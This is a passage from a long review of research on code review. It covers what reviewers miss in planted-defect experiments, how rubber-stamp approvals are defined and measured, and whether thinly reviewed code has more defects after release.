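| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues write that reviewers with security instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is also an odds ratio. The share who found at least one tripled, from 24% to 72%, which is still remarkable for such an easy measure.

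Reviewers with ordinary instructions who missed the logged password most often said they had been focusing on something other than security, such as readability. A prompt to look for security problems can help with that, but more than half of the reviewers who were looking for them still missed the password. The most common reason given for missing the MD5 vulnerability was a lack of knowledge, which a prompt can't supply.

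In a real change, the instruction to focus on security might lead reviewers to overlook ordinary bugs. The experiment could not measure this effect because the researchers had removed every other problem they could find from the code.

A colleague's comment can also prompt reviewers to find similar bugs. Spadini and colleagues asked 85 developers to review one of two small Java changes, each with three planted bugs. In the first change, two of the bugs were missing checks for "null", an absent value that can crash a program. Of the 21 reviewers who saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of these bugs, 13 found the other, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see the comment. Everyone had instructions to find as many bugs as possible. The effect is very likely real, but with so few people its size is uncertain.

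In the second change, the comment pointed out a corner-case bug but did not clearly affect whether reviewers found another one (45% with the comment, 32% without). This is probably because reviewers already look for corner cases, whereas they tend to assume that some other part of the program has checked for null.

Spadini and colleagues expected a comment to distract reviewers from bugs of other kinds. They concluded that it does not, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the first change, 67% of those who saw the comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 82% of those who did not see it. That difference is not statistically significant, but an experiment with 38 people could easily miss a real drop of this size.

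### Checklists and guided strategies

Checklists surprisingly added almost nothing in the security experiment, even though both versions had items that pointed to the two vulnerabilities. Of the 76 people who received one, 32 said it had helped them, for instance by making them look again at the logging code. Others said they had ignored it or had read it only after finishing the review. A checklist can also direct someone to the right line without helping them judge it. One participant had considered MD5 during the review and thought it was a good choice.

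Wurzel Gonçalves (2022) tested checklists in more general reviewing. Professional developers each reviewed three changes in their own way, with a checklist, or with a guided checklist that included a review strategy. Guidance had no strong relationship with performance. The checklist showed some potential to reduce mental load, but people under a higher load performed better, possibly because most participants found few defects. If so, reducing mental load may not help much.

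*Checklists make for better software*, a Horizons magazine article about the experiment, is more positive about checklists for tasks that are not too complex. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons that the guided checklist didn't help with complex changes because it restricted people's own approach, and that a simple checklist gave better results for those changes. The participants had little reviewing experience, so experts might respond differently.

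### How experienced reviewers read real changes

In most of these experiments, volunteers read a short, unfamiliar change from beginning to end. To see what happens at work, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud as they reviewed 25 changes from their own queues for *Code Review Comprehension* (2025). Colleagues had recommended most of the reviewers as excellent. The changes ranged from 2 lines to more than 34,000, though the largest was mostly an automatically generated file.

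The reviewers usually started by finding out what the change was for. They used the title and description in 21 of the 25 reviews, and in 11 they used the issue tracker, where teams record bugs and planned work. From this they worked out what the code should look like, then compared the code with it. Several had already agreed on the solution with the author, so they mostly checked that the code matched it. One reviewer moved through a change very quickly because they checked every change to that project and knew the code well.

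The reviewers read changes of up to about 180 lines in the order shown. With larger changes, some reviewed the easy files first to get them out of the way. Others began with the core of the change and followed its effects through the program, or split the change into pieces such as individual commits. They gave less effort to generated files, documentation, renamed items and often tests. On a later pass over the same change, one reviewer skipped files that had no comments.

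Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues distinguish four depths of review. In a full review, the reviewer understands the whole change. A focused review covers certain aspects, such as the reviewer's area of expertise, and a partial review covers only some sections. In a shallow review, the reviewer understands the change only superficially and relies on other evidence, such as passing tests or another reviewer's expertise. One team leader said he trusted the automated tests when a pull request was really big.

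Reviewers stopped when they had checked the parts they thought necessary, understood enough and had no open questions. Some stopped because further comments no longer seemed worthwhile, or because they ran out of time or energy. Five of the 25 reviews ended in approval. Four of these covered changes of 41 lines or fewer, and the fifth covered a change of about 420 lines that the reviewer had already seen.

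The reviewers had strong reputations and knew a researcher was watching. One said being watched had probably made the review more thorough than usual. Everyday reviews by average developers therefore likely involve at least as much selective reading. Nobody had planted defects in the changes, so the study can't show how many defects reviewers missed by skipping code.

### From volunteers to daily work

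Detection rates in the experiments may be lower or higher than in ordinary reviewing. The volunteers didn't know the code, couldn't ask its author questions and had no responsibility for what happened to it. A maintainer of the same program might well have found more. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that higher stakes make people more attentive.

However, the volunteers had only one short change to read and no queue waiting. The researchers recruited them mainly through social media, online forums and personal contacts, and the reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. Only about three in ten of those who opened the experiments were included in the results, and this group may have been unusually conscientious. The code also had more faults than usual. A developer who has just approved 50 sound changes in a row may be less alert than a volunteer who suspects that there is something to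 find.

The differences between groups are more likely to carry over to workplace reviews than the percentages, because unfamiliar code and low stakes affected every group alike. Asking colleagues to look for security problems will probably help them find more, though perhaps not three times as many. The prompt might also become less effective if it appeared on every change. The effect of a file's position is harder to extrapolate. Experienced reviewers often choose their own order for large changes, which could remove the disadvantage of being listed last, but whatever they leave until the end may get less attention instead.

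The experiments also share some limitations. Most used Java and code written for the experiment, and several used the same browser-based review tool. Alberto Bacchelli is an author of all the experiments and of the Microsoft study of what reviewers look for. The findings would be much more secure if other teams replicated them on code the reviewers know.

### What a missed defect reveals about the reviewer

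Even so, the experiments are good evidence of what sincere reviewers miss, because the researchers tried to exclude insincere ones. The 2021 vulnerability experiment, for example, counted only participants who wrote at least one comment. Of the 66 who reviewed the unchecked number, 52 missed it.

This limits what anyone can infer from a missed defect. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 approvals are rubber stamps and that those reviewers miss every defect. If all 100 changes contain the unchecked number, the 20 rubber-stampers miss it, and so do about 63 of the 80 sincere reviewers. A miss therefore raises the probability of a rubber stamp only from 20% to 24%. For SQL injection, which 35% of sincere reviewers missed, the probability rises to 42%. For the logged password, which 32 of 33 reviewers missed without a prompt, it barely changes.

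Reviewers who missed one defect in a change were not significantly more likely to miss another, although they should have been if misses were mainly due to carelessness. In the file-order experiment, 50% of those who found the corner case also found the missing break, compared with 44% of those who missed the corner case, a difference well within chance. Braz and colleagues in 2021 and Spadini and colleagues also found no significant link. The lack of a link is partly because the researchers had excluded people who skimmed, which left less variation in effort. The evidence on time is mixed. Longer reviews were more likely to catch the logged password, but in the file-order experiment time did not predict whether a reviewer found either defect.

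Finding a defect is much stronger evidence, since a reviewer who points out a subtle fault must have examined at least that part of the code. Repeated misses can also suggest inattention, but only for defects the reviewer would recognise. A reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is insecure will keep approving it, however carefully they read.

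## What counts as a rubber stamp, and how common it is

A rubber stamp is an approval given without any examination that could have changed the decision. An approval meets this definition if, had the change contained a fault the reviewer would recognise, the reviewer would have had no chance of noticing it and withholding approval. A reviewer can therefore miss a defect, approve within seconds or write nothing without having rubber-stamped the change.

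An approval is a rubber stamp unless the reviewer looks at the change and is willing to reject it. For example, a junior developer may read every line of a manager's change but never dare to reject it. That approval is a rubber stamp because it was certain from the start, although the review may still help if the manager acts on the comments.

Under this definition, someone who skims two files out of twenty, and would object to an obvious fault in either, has done a poor review but has not rubber-stamped the change. Counting every approval without an adequate examination as a rubber stamp would be closer to what worries most teams, but people would then have to agree on how much reading is adequate. Most researchers have counted something broader than rubber stamps, such as superficial reviews or reviews without comments.

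### Hard cases

Approving a 500-line change after ten seconds is almost certainly a rubber stamp, unless the reviewer had seen the code before. Approving a one-line spelling correction that quickly is not, because the reviewer has probably read all of it and would have noticed a new misspelling.

By the same reasoning, an expert who reads quickly and finds nothing is not rubber-stamping. In *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, Doğan and Tüzün (2022) set out to define and count bad reviewing habits, which they call smells. One smell is the "LGTM review", in which a reviewer pays little attention and approves directly. A developer they interviewed objected that this definition would wrongly include the times when he finds nothing wrong with a change and approves it immediately, as he sometimes does.

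If a reviewer has already gone through the finished code with its author in person, the approval just records that review. But if they only agreed on a design before the author wrote the code, the reviewer doesn't yet know whether the code follows it, so approving the change without opening it is a rubber stamp.

Some teams make reviewers approve the same edits twice. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup where the platform cancelled approvals whenever someone added a commit to the branch. Before each merge, a script updated the branch with the latest shared code, which could add a commit even when the author's own edits had not changed. A reviewer can rely on their earlier reading if they confirm that the diff is the same, but approving again without checking is a rubber stamp even if the update contains nothing new, because the reviewer would have approved new code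 just as readily.

Approvals based on trust in the author are harder to classify. A reviewer who trusts the author may read less of the change, which is often sensible, or read none of it, which makes the approval a rubber stamp. A rubber stamp can still be reasonable if the author is reliable and the change is small, since the risk is low and the reviewer may have better uses for the time. But it does harm even then, because colleagues and auditors will assume a second person checked the code.

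An approval from a reviewer who checked only whether the tests passed is a borderline case. The reviewer did examine something, and would have refused if the tests had failed. But if the merge gate already requires passing tests, the platform would have blocked the change anyway, so the approval adds nothing and is best treated as a rubber stamp.

Two colleague who approve each other's work unread are the clearest case of rubber-stamping, but they are hard to identify from records. Doğan and Tüzün searched for "review buddies", which they defined as reviewers who handled at least half the changes of an author with 50 or more contributions. They found one for 150 of 492 such authors in four projects that use the review tool Gerrit, and for 3 of 59 in four projects on GitHub. These pairs did not necessarily review each other, and nothing indicates that the reviewers approved changes without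 reading them. If only two people understand a component, they will often review each other, and those may be the best reviews available.

### Approvals that say only "LGTM"

In a short blog post, *"LGTM" isn't automatically a bad code review comment* (2024), Lacey defends the bare "LGTM", which many developers treat as a sign of laziness. Lacey argues that a reviewer's job is to check that the code does what it should and that they are happy to have it in the code base. If both are true, the reviewer has no duty to write more. Comments written to prove that the reviewer looked waste the reviewer's time, and also the author's if they need an answer.

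Lacey is right that writing comments and examining code are different things. Requiring a remark with every approval would probably produce more remarks about variable names, which would make comments even weaker evidence of careful reading. One respondent to Doğan and Tüzün's survey described a better standard, which a reviewer can meet while writing only "LGTM". Reviewers at his company ask whether they would be comfortable taking ownership of the change and committing it under their own name.

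The argument is weaker for a long series of approvals. Lacey concedes that someone who only ever reviews this way should raise concerns, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a careful reviewer has nothing to add to 70% of changes. If the changes are unrelated, the chance of 20 silent approvals in a row is 0.7 to the power of 20, or less than one in a thousand. But a careful reviewer who receives mostly trivial changes, or changes from one very good author, could easily approve 20 in a row without comment.

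### Self-approval and missing review

A change can also reach the shared code without a second person's approval, if the author merges it unreviewed or, where the tool allows it, approves it themselves. The records then show that nobody else reviewed the change, whereas a rubber stamp leaves a record of a review that did not really happen.

Doğan and Tüzün counted unreviewed and self-reviewed changes together. After removing reviews by bots, they found that about 35% of 226,292 merged changes in eight open-source projects had no reviewer other than the author. The share ranged from 4% at Qt, a toolkit for building applications, to 60% at LibreOffice, an office suite. The projects' rules probably explain part of the gap. Qt tells contributors not to approve their own changes, while LibreOffice lets core developers do so to signal that no review is needed. Size does not explain much, since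 the share at LibreOffice was higher for large changes (71%) than for the smallest ones (55%).

The study's best-known result is that 72.2% of the changes had at least one smell. The smells counted were missing reviews, reviews that took more than two days, long exchanges between author and reviewer, very large changes, and changes with no proper explanation or linked issue. The figure does not measure careless approval, because Doğan and Tüzün left out LGTM reviews after the developers they consulted doubted that anyone could detect them accurately. All 32 survey respondents agreed that such reviews are a bad practice, and 15 put how often they encounter them at 3 or more on a five-point scale. The respondents came from the researchers' own contacts, mostly at large software companies, so the survey is only a rough indication that developers are familiar with the problem.

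### What the published figures count

Other studies report percentages that readers could mistake for a rate of rubber-stamping. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) follows up the taxonomy by comparing reviews with and without comments in five large projects. Graphite, which sells code review software, published figures under the title *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review*. *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review* (Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues) examines 100 reviews from OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studies changes to projects' instruction files for AI coding agents.

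| Source | What they counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gön and colleagues | Reviews without comments | Pull requests from five large projects | 64.7% |
| Graphite | Approvals without any comment | Pull requests merged by active committers since January 2023 | 46% |
| Graphite | The same, plus reviews of fewer than three words | As above | 65% |
| Chouchen and colleagues | Reviews judged shallow | 100 OpenStack reviews, 2011 to 2019 | 14% |
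| Yang and colleagues | Brief sign-offs such as "LGTM" | Human comments on agent instruction files | 18.9% |

The two figures near 65% may not measure the same thing, so they may not confirm each other. Graphite's 65% includes the 19% of pull requests whose reviews contained a word or two, usually some form of "LGTM", a thumbs-up or "thank you". Its figure for approvals with no comment is 46%.

Graphite's 46% figure covers only active committers, but this makes little difference, since the figure for all developers is 49%. A more serious problem is that Graphite says it selected pull requests "without any reviews, comments, or change requests", so some of the 46% may have had no review at all. Graphite calls these merges "blind approvals", but it has no evidence of what the reviewers read.

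Chouchen and colleagues came closer to judging the reviews themselves. Three people read each discussion and the code it concerned, spending 5 to 25 minutes on each, and agreed well on which reviews were shallow. But their definition of shallow includes reviews that concentrate on code style or minor issues. A reviewer who complains about spacing has looked at the code and could have noticed a more serious problem, so many shallow reviews are not rubber stamps. They found 14 shallow reviews in a sample of only 100, so the true share in OpenStack could plausibly be between about 9% and 22%.

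Yang and colleagues' figure is a share of comments, so a pull request with ten detailed comments and one "LGTM" contributes one sign-off among eleven comments. They included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author. This leaves out pull requests approved without any reviewer comments, where rubber stamps are most likely.

### How many silent approvals are superficial

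Gön and colleagues give the best evidence on how a lack of comments relates to superficial review. They examined reviews by hand and found that those without comments were superficial 3.5 times as often as those with comments, which makes a lack of comments a real warning sign. If the ratio holds for all the pull requests in the study, about one superficial review in seven still had comments.

The ratio alone does not show how common superficial reviews were. Yang and colleagues give an "LGTM rate" of 18%, citing both the taxonomy and its follow-up. The taxonomy did not measure LGTM reviews, so the figure presumably comes from the follow-up's manual analysis. If that rate applies to all the pull requests, about 24% of reviews without comments were superficial, compared with 7% of those with comments.

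This estimate is uncertain even if the 18% is correct. People who judge a review from its records can't see how much the reviewer read. They may be more likely to call a review superficial when it has no comments, which would exaggerate the ratio. They may also have counted some silent approvals of simple changes as adequate reviews when nobody had opened the changes.

None of the published percentages measures the rate of rubber stamps. The share of approvals without comments includes approvals from reviewers who read everything and had no objection, as many at Google may have done. The true rate could also be higher than that share, because a reviewer can write "LGTM, thanks" without opening a file. Measuring it would require knowing what each reviewer examined and whether they would have refused a bad change, and none of these studies had that information.

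The evidence therefore does not support the claim that two-thirds of approvals are rubber stamps, but it leaves room for a substantial minority.

### What happened after silent approvals

Gön and colleagues also found that pull requests without review comments had more late commits, which are commits the author added after the reviewer's approval. One explanation is that the reviewer approved too early and the author then found problems that a careful reviewer would have caught.

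Approvals without comments could be followed by more late commits even if all the reviewers had read equally carefully. When a reviewer comments, the author usually makes the corrections before the approval, whereas an approval without comments comes at once, so fixes for anything the author notices afterwards become late commits. Late commits still matter wherever the earlier approval remains valid, because they may have gone unreviewed.

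The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often people reopened the issues linked to the pull requests. A reopened issue usually means that a fix did not work, so this is some evidence against large harm from silent approvals. But a change can fix the reported problem and still introduce a fault elsewhere, which people would normally report as a new issue. Studies of other projects that looked for such faults directly found more of them where review was thin.

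### Workload and unfamiliar code

Developers name several causes of careless approval, but researchers have tested few of them. Doğan and Tüzün list three, drawn from their survey, interviews and earlier literature: the reviewer doesn't know the code, is too busy, or doesn't pay attention. They note that company rules may force reviewers who are busy or don't know the code to respond when they would rather decline. Approving is then the easiest way to clear the request.

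Reviewers may rubber-stamp unfamiliar code because they don't understand it well enough to disagree. Doğan and Tüzün quote a Microsoft developer from an earlier study who called some large changes an incomprehensible mess. The change's author ends up explaining the code, and the reviewer can only "parrot back what they say". The reviewer may spend an hour on the change and still have no independent basis for refusing it.

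Review workload is uneven. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of open-source projects in which the busiest 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews. It also reports a randomised trial at Meta, with 28,000 code authors, that tried to spread the work more evenly. For half of the authors, the tool that suggests reviewers favoured people who had recently spent less time reviewing. There was no detectable change in how long reviews took overall or how long reviewers spent looking at each change.

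That result doesn't show that overwork is harmless, because the trial barely reduced the load on the busiest reviewers. Authors often ignored the less busy candidate and chose someone more experienced further down the list. The workload of the top suggested reviewer fell by about 18%, but the average for the top three did not fall significantly.

### Shared responsibility

When several people could review a change, each may assume that someone else will do it properly, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Rigby and colleagues tested a version of it at Meta in spring 2023, on changes that authors had sent to a whole team without naming an individual. They split 12,500 authors evenly into two groups. In one group, the team remained the only reviewer. In the other, the tool also assigned the change to one person, chosen at random from its top three recommended reviewers.

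Naming an individual reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%, counting the wait for a reviewer but not the time the author spent revising the code. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly between the groups. One developer worried that named reviewers would neglect other work, but the researchers found no evidence that changes that already had an individual reviewer took longer than before.

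The trial is strong evidence that shared responsibility delays reviews, but it gives no evidence that shared responsibility makes them shallower. People who opened a change sent to a team apparently spent about as long on it as people the tool had named as reviewers, although a small difference could have gone undetected.

The trial also didn't test the situation most likely to produce rubber stamps, in which a change needs two approvals and each reviewer relies on the other. Someone who picks up a change from a team's queue has accepted responsibility for it, whereas someone who adds a second approval may feel that the work is already done. Graphite reports that 8.4% of merged pull requests had several approvers who all wrote nothing. Some of these approvers may have relied on each other, but the records would look the same if they had all read the change and liked it.

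### Pressure for speed and deference to the author

Pressure to approve often comes from the code's author. Doğan and Tüzün quote a warning from a Microsoft developer blog that a sign-off doesn't help if the reviewer gave it only because the author was complaining about being blocked.

Attempts to fix slow reviews may add to this pressure. In the eight projects that Doğan and Tüzün studied, 22% of reviews on Gerrit and 42% of those on GitHub took longer than two days, which they counted as a smell. A team that sets a two-day target will probably get faster responses, but a reviewer with no time to read can meet it by approving the change unread. In the Meta trial, however, reviews finished sooner without a detectable fall in reading time, because people started them earlier. None of these studies compared how carefully people reviewed with and without a deadline.

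Reviewers may defer to friends as well as to higher-ranking colleagues. Doğan and Tüzün quote Qt's guideline against approving a change just because it would be convenient for a colleague across the corridor. They also cite a study of fairness in OpenStack which found that some developers look out for their friends to the project's detriment.

Personal ties influence who reviews what. In Rigby and colleagues' model for predicting who would review a change at Meta, the strongest predictor was how long a candidate had spent looking at that author's changes in the previous 90 days. It contributed about 34% of the model's predictive power, compared with about 5% for past work on the same files. Familiarity with an author may make a reviewer more lenient or better at spotting that author's usual mistakes, and the model can't distinguish between these effects.

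Repetition might also make reviews less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of agent-written code approved more and commented less as they gained experience. This could be because they paid less attention or because they knew better what to expect.

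## Do thinly reviewed changes cause more defects later?

If reviewers who barely look at a change let defects through, some of those defects should surface after release, and the parts of a program with the thinnest review should have the most defects. Reopened issues did not clearly rise after silent approvals, but they are a narrow sign of harm, so several research teams have counted later defects directly.

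The best-known of these studies found more later defects in thinly reviewed code, but a replication that used some of the same data found that review measures explained almost none of the variation in defects. Neither study can establish whether thin review causes defects, because risky code tends to have more defects and also receive more review.

### The study of Qt, VTK and ITK

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) covers two releases of Qt, one of VTK (a 3D graphics toolkit) and one of ITK (an image analysis toolkit). All three projects review changes in Gerrit. The researchers also considered Android and LibreOffice but could link only 2% and 14% of their changes to a review.

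They compared components, meaning directories of source files. For each component, they counted post-release defects, defined as defects fixed in the six months after the release. They identified the fixes by searching change descriptions for a defect number together with a word such as "bug" or "fix".

Review coverage was the proportion of a component's changes that had a linked review. Review participation consisted of three further proportions:

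- changes that only their own author had approved
- changes approved without a comment from any other team member, ignoring automated messages
- changes approved at more than 200 lines an hour, measured from upload to approval, so that waiting counts as reading

McIntosh and colleagues then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

post-release defects = β₀ + β₁ × review measure + β₂ × size + β₃ × earlier defects + …

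Each coefficient (β) estimates how the number of defects varies with one measure when the others stay the same. The other candidate measures included code complexity, the amount of recent editing, how scattered the edits were, and the number of authors, including minor authors, who each made less than 5% of the changes. The researchers removed measures that overlapped too closely with others or did not significantly improve the fit.

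They tested participation only in components where every change had been reviewed, so that low coverage wouldn't distort the results. Just eight of VTK's 170 components qualified, so they left VTK out of this analysis.

| Higher share of changes that were… | Qt 5.0 | Qt 5.1 | VTK | ITK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | Fewer defects | No clear link | Fewer defects | No clear link |
| Approved only by their author | More defects | No clear link | Not tested | No clear link |
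| Approved without discussion | More defects | More defects | Not tested | More defects |
| Approved faster than 200 lines an hour | No clear link | More defects | Not tested | No clear link |

Only the lack of discussion was consistently linked to defects, but the largest estimate was for self-approval. A typical Qt 5.0 component would have five additional defects if authors alone had approved at least 84% of its changes. The largest estimate for review coverage was two additional defects, in Qt 5.0 components where less than 6% of changes had been reviewed.

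These numbers are less precise than they look because McIntosh and colleagues rounded every positive estimate up to the next whole number, so an estimate of 0.1 defects became one defect. For example, they report that a typical Qt 5.1 component would have a defect once 13% of its changes lacked discussion, but this means only that the estimate had risen above zero.

The coverage results are also fragile. In Qt 5.0, 87% of the components with defects had full coverage, barely less than the 90% for all components. A simple comparison of fully reviewed components with the rest found a significant difference only in Qt 5.1, where the regression had found no clear link. The same team extended the analysis in 2016, allowing for curved relationships and counting thinly reviewed changes instead of using proportions. Coverage then had a significant link with defects in Qt 5.1 but no longer in Qt 5.0.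 In the participation models, self-approval no longer had a significant link with defects, and in ITK a higher number of hasty reviews was associated with fewer defects.

McIntosh and colleagues found some individual components that fit the argument but also have other explanations. Nine components of Qt's serial-port code had many defects and review coverage of at most 10%. Developers had started this code before Qt adopted Gerrit, in an experimental area with lax rules, so the code was new as well as largely unreviewed. In components that kept Qt compatible with its previous version, more than 90% of changes had no discussion. The researchers suspected that the team's attention had moved to newer features. If so, the developers writing the changes may have been as inattentive as the reviewers.

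### Evidence from other projects

Several other studies found that thin review is associated with more defects. Bavota and Russo (2015) studied three large open-source systems in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*. Unreviewed code in those systems was twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed code, according to a summary in *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review* by Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016). This difference is large, but it concerns code that nobody reviewed rather than code that was thinly reviewed. Developers also do not choose at random which changes skip review, and an urgent fix, for example, may be both unreviewed and badly written.

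*Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2015) compared the reviews of defective and clean files in Qt. According to Shimagaki and colleagues, reviewers tended to be less careful with files that later turned out to be defective, and code with several reviewers tended to have fewer defects than code with few. The 2015 study shares a project and two researchers with the 2014 study, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

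In a 2015 study of Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, Kononenko and colleagues traced bugs to the individual changes that had introduced them and linked those changes to their reviews. Shimagaki and colleagues summarise the result as showing that changes with more review participation were less likely to introduce defects. Tracing bugs to changes is an important improvement over studying directories, because the defects in a directory with many undiscussed changes may have come from the changes that people discussed at length.

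The pattern did not appear in the same form at Sony Mobile, where Shimagaki and colleagues studied smartphone software built on Android by about 1,000 developers. Once they accounted for size, past defects and similar features, none of the earlier measures of coverage or participation helped to explain whether a component had at least one post-release defect. These measures included self-approval, hasty review and lack of discussion.

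Three measures that the researchers designed for the company, however, were linked to defects. Components had fewer defects if more of their code came from inside Sony Mobile, and more defects if authors were often the only people to test their own changes. They also had fewer defects if the size of changes varied more between revisions during review, which the researchers took as a sign of effort to improve them. Adding the last two measures barely improved the model's ability to distinguish defective components from clean ones. On a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, its score, corrected for overfitting, rose from 0.669 to 0.674.

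Engineers at Sony Mobile explained why the usual measures of review thoroughness might have failed there. Many developers discussed code in person, sometimes in Japanese, so a change with no written comments could have had a long discussion. Review time depended on priorities because urgent fixes were reviewed first. All 25 senior engineers who answered a follow-up survey agreed that priorities could make review time meaningless as a measure. The Sony Mobile result is therefore weak evidence that thin review is harmless, because the records may not have shown which reviews were thin.

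The in-house measure has a similar problem. The extra defects could have arisen because individual changes to outside code had not gone through Sony Mobile's own review, or because outside code took more time and effort to understand, extend or repair, as 23 of the 25 senior engineers agreed.

### What the replication changed

In *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the 2016 version of the analysis on the original Qt data, which McIntosh had given them. They also applied the method to six releases of Google Chrome. They considered ITK too small for a meaningful model because only 24 of its components had defects.

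Their main test compared each model's adjusted R² with and without the review measures. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in defects that a model accounts for, with a penalty for using more measures. Removing the review measures lowered it from 62% to 61% in Qt 5.0 and from 66% to 64% in Qt 5.1. In Chrome it never fell by more than two percentage points, and in four of the six releases it did not fall at all. Past defects, the number of authors and the amount of code accounted for most of the variation that the models explained.

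The results for the review measures also varied between projects and releases. Discussion length was among the most influential measures in Qt but had no significant effect in any Chrome release. Rushed reviews had a significant effect in only three of the six Chrome releases. If thin review had a large and general effect on defects, the results should have been more consistent.

Two teams reached different conclusions from the same data partly because they chose different measures. Many of the measures are correlated, so analysts have to leave some out, and the choice affects what the others appear to explain. The 2016 model for Qt 5.0 left out past defects as redundant, whereas Krutauz and colleagues kept them and found them significant. Without past defects in the model, a review measure can appear important merely because reviewers treat code with a history of defects differently. This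 omission can't be the whole explanation, however, because the 2014 model included past defects and still showed a link between undiscussed changes and later defects.

Krutauz and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows connect statistically related measures. A computer searches for the arrangement of arrows that best fits the data, so the researcher does not have to decide beforehand which measures to drop. Two measures may be connected only through a third. For example, undiscussed changes might be common in directories that have had many defects, and those directories might go on to have more. If the past defects were already known, knowing that changes went undiscussed would then not help predict future defects.

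In the network for all the Qt and Chrome data, past defects, the number of minor authors and the amount of code had direct links to post-release defects, while the review measures had only indirect links. Krutauz and colleagues found no direct effect of the review measures.

That conclusion is slightly too strong for their own results. When they combined only the two Qt releases, undiscussed changes had a direct connection to later defects. About 7% of directories with no undiscussed changes had a post-release defect, compared with 41% of those with two or more. But this measure is a count, so a frequently changed directory can have many undiscussed changes even if its reviewers discuss most changes. The gap may therefore largely reflect how much people had edited the code.

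The replication removes most of the statistical support for a large effect but does not show that the effect is zero. Krutauz and colleagues discussed their findings with McIntosh, who did not expect review measures to explain more than traditional ones such as size. That is compatible with a modest effect. A measure can add little to R² and still matter to a team, because differences in size and history between directories account for most of the variation in defects.

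Three years after the replication, Kudrjavets and Rastogi still cited the original finding that "poorly-reviewed code has a negative impact on software quality" as a reason to worry about speeding up reviews. Krutauz and colleagues were able to replicate that study, but few others in this field are easy to replicate. Wang, Ueda and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Benchmark Code Review Studies?*, examined 112 papers on code review and found 457 different metrics. Of the 84 papers that used quantitative or mixed methods, only half provided data that would allow a replication.

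### How risk distorts the comparison

The most obvious confounder is the riskiness of the code, which affects both how thoroughly people review a change and how many defects appear later. Developers usually know which parts of a program are delicate, and they ask more people to review changes to them. Delicate code also breaks more often, so well-reviewed code can have more defects even when review prevents some.

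Suppose, as an invented example, that a team makes 1,000 risky changes and 1,000 simple ones. Without review, 30% of the risky changes and 4% of the simple ones would cause a defect. Careful review catches half of these defects, and thin review catches none. The team sensibly gives careful review to 800 of the risky changes but only 200 of the simple ones.

| | Carefully reviewed | Defects that escape | Thinly reviewed | Defects that escape |
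|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Simple changes | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All changes | 1,000 | 124 (12.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Careful review halves the defects in both risky and simple changes, but carefully reviewed changes still have more defects overall because a larger share of them are risky. An analyst who couldn't tell risky changes from simple ones would conclude that careful review makes code worse.

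In the Chrome data, code with more reviews or reviewers was more likely to have defects. In release 39, 18% of directories with fewer than ten reviews had a post-release defect, compared with 70% of those with 36 or more. In the combined network, the estimated chance of a defect rose from 20% to 33% when there were five or more reviewers. Krutauz and colleagues found that the number of reviewers was linked to defects through the number of authors. Code that many people edit has more reviewers and more opportunities for mistakes, so the pattern doesn't suggest that reviewers cause defects.

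Confounding can also exaggerate the harm of thin review. A deadline may lead an author to write carelessly and a reviewer to approve without reading. Some of the extra defects would then have occurred even with a diligent reviewer. The neglected compatibility code in Qt may be an example. Because the two biases work in opposite directions, there is no general way to tell whether the published associations are too large or too small.

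Controlling for size, past defects and the number of authors removes some of the confounding, but these variables are measured per directory. They don't capture the difference between a 30-line change that rewrote a locking mechanism and one that renamed a variable, which the reviewers could see when they decided how closely to read.

Controlling for past defects can also remove part of the effect that researchers are looking for. If reviewers have neglected a directory for years, thin review caused some of its past defects. Comparing it only with directories that have had equally many defects captures only the harm added by the latest period of neglect. But without that control, risky code looks badly reviewed, and no choice of control variables in these data avoids both problems.

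Defect counts in all these studies are also biased because they include only defects that somebody noticed, and people notice more defects in code that many customers use. That code probably gets closer review too. A defect in a rarely used, thinly reviewed component may stay hidden past the six-month window, which would make thin review look safer than it is.

### The claim that reviews seldom find bugs

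Another objection is that code reviews seldom find bugs, as Czerwonka and colleagues argued in 2015. If so, replacing careful reviews with rubber stamps would let few additional defects through, which would explain the replication's weak results.

Bacchelli and Bird's finding that few review comments concern defects supports the claim that reviews seldom find bugs, but it doesn't show that review has little value. Suppose one change in 20 contains a serious defect and reviewers catch half of them. Then 39 of every 40 reviews find no serious defect, and most developers would say that reviews seldom find bugs. Yet the reviews have halved the number of serious defects that reach the shared code. Whether this justifies the time spent on review depends on how much harm an escaped defect would do, which is very different for a payment system and an internal dashboard.

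Reading code can find defects when people put enough effort into it. Krutauz and colleagues recount that Fagan's inspections at IBM found 38 defects per 1,000 lines, 82% of all those found in the product, while unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, found 8 per 1,000 lines. The inspectors may have had the advantage of going first. Reviewing was much lighter in the later experiments with planted defects, but some volunteers still found defects that others missed.

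Those experiments are in some ways better evidence that rubber stamps do harm than any of the studies of released software. Reviewers who read the code find at least some defects that a rubber stamp would miss. Unless testing catches all of these before release, rubber-stamping must let additional defects through. The number and severity of those defects remain unknown.

Rubber-stamping may also lead authors to take less care once they realise that nobody is reading.

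### What would settle the question

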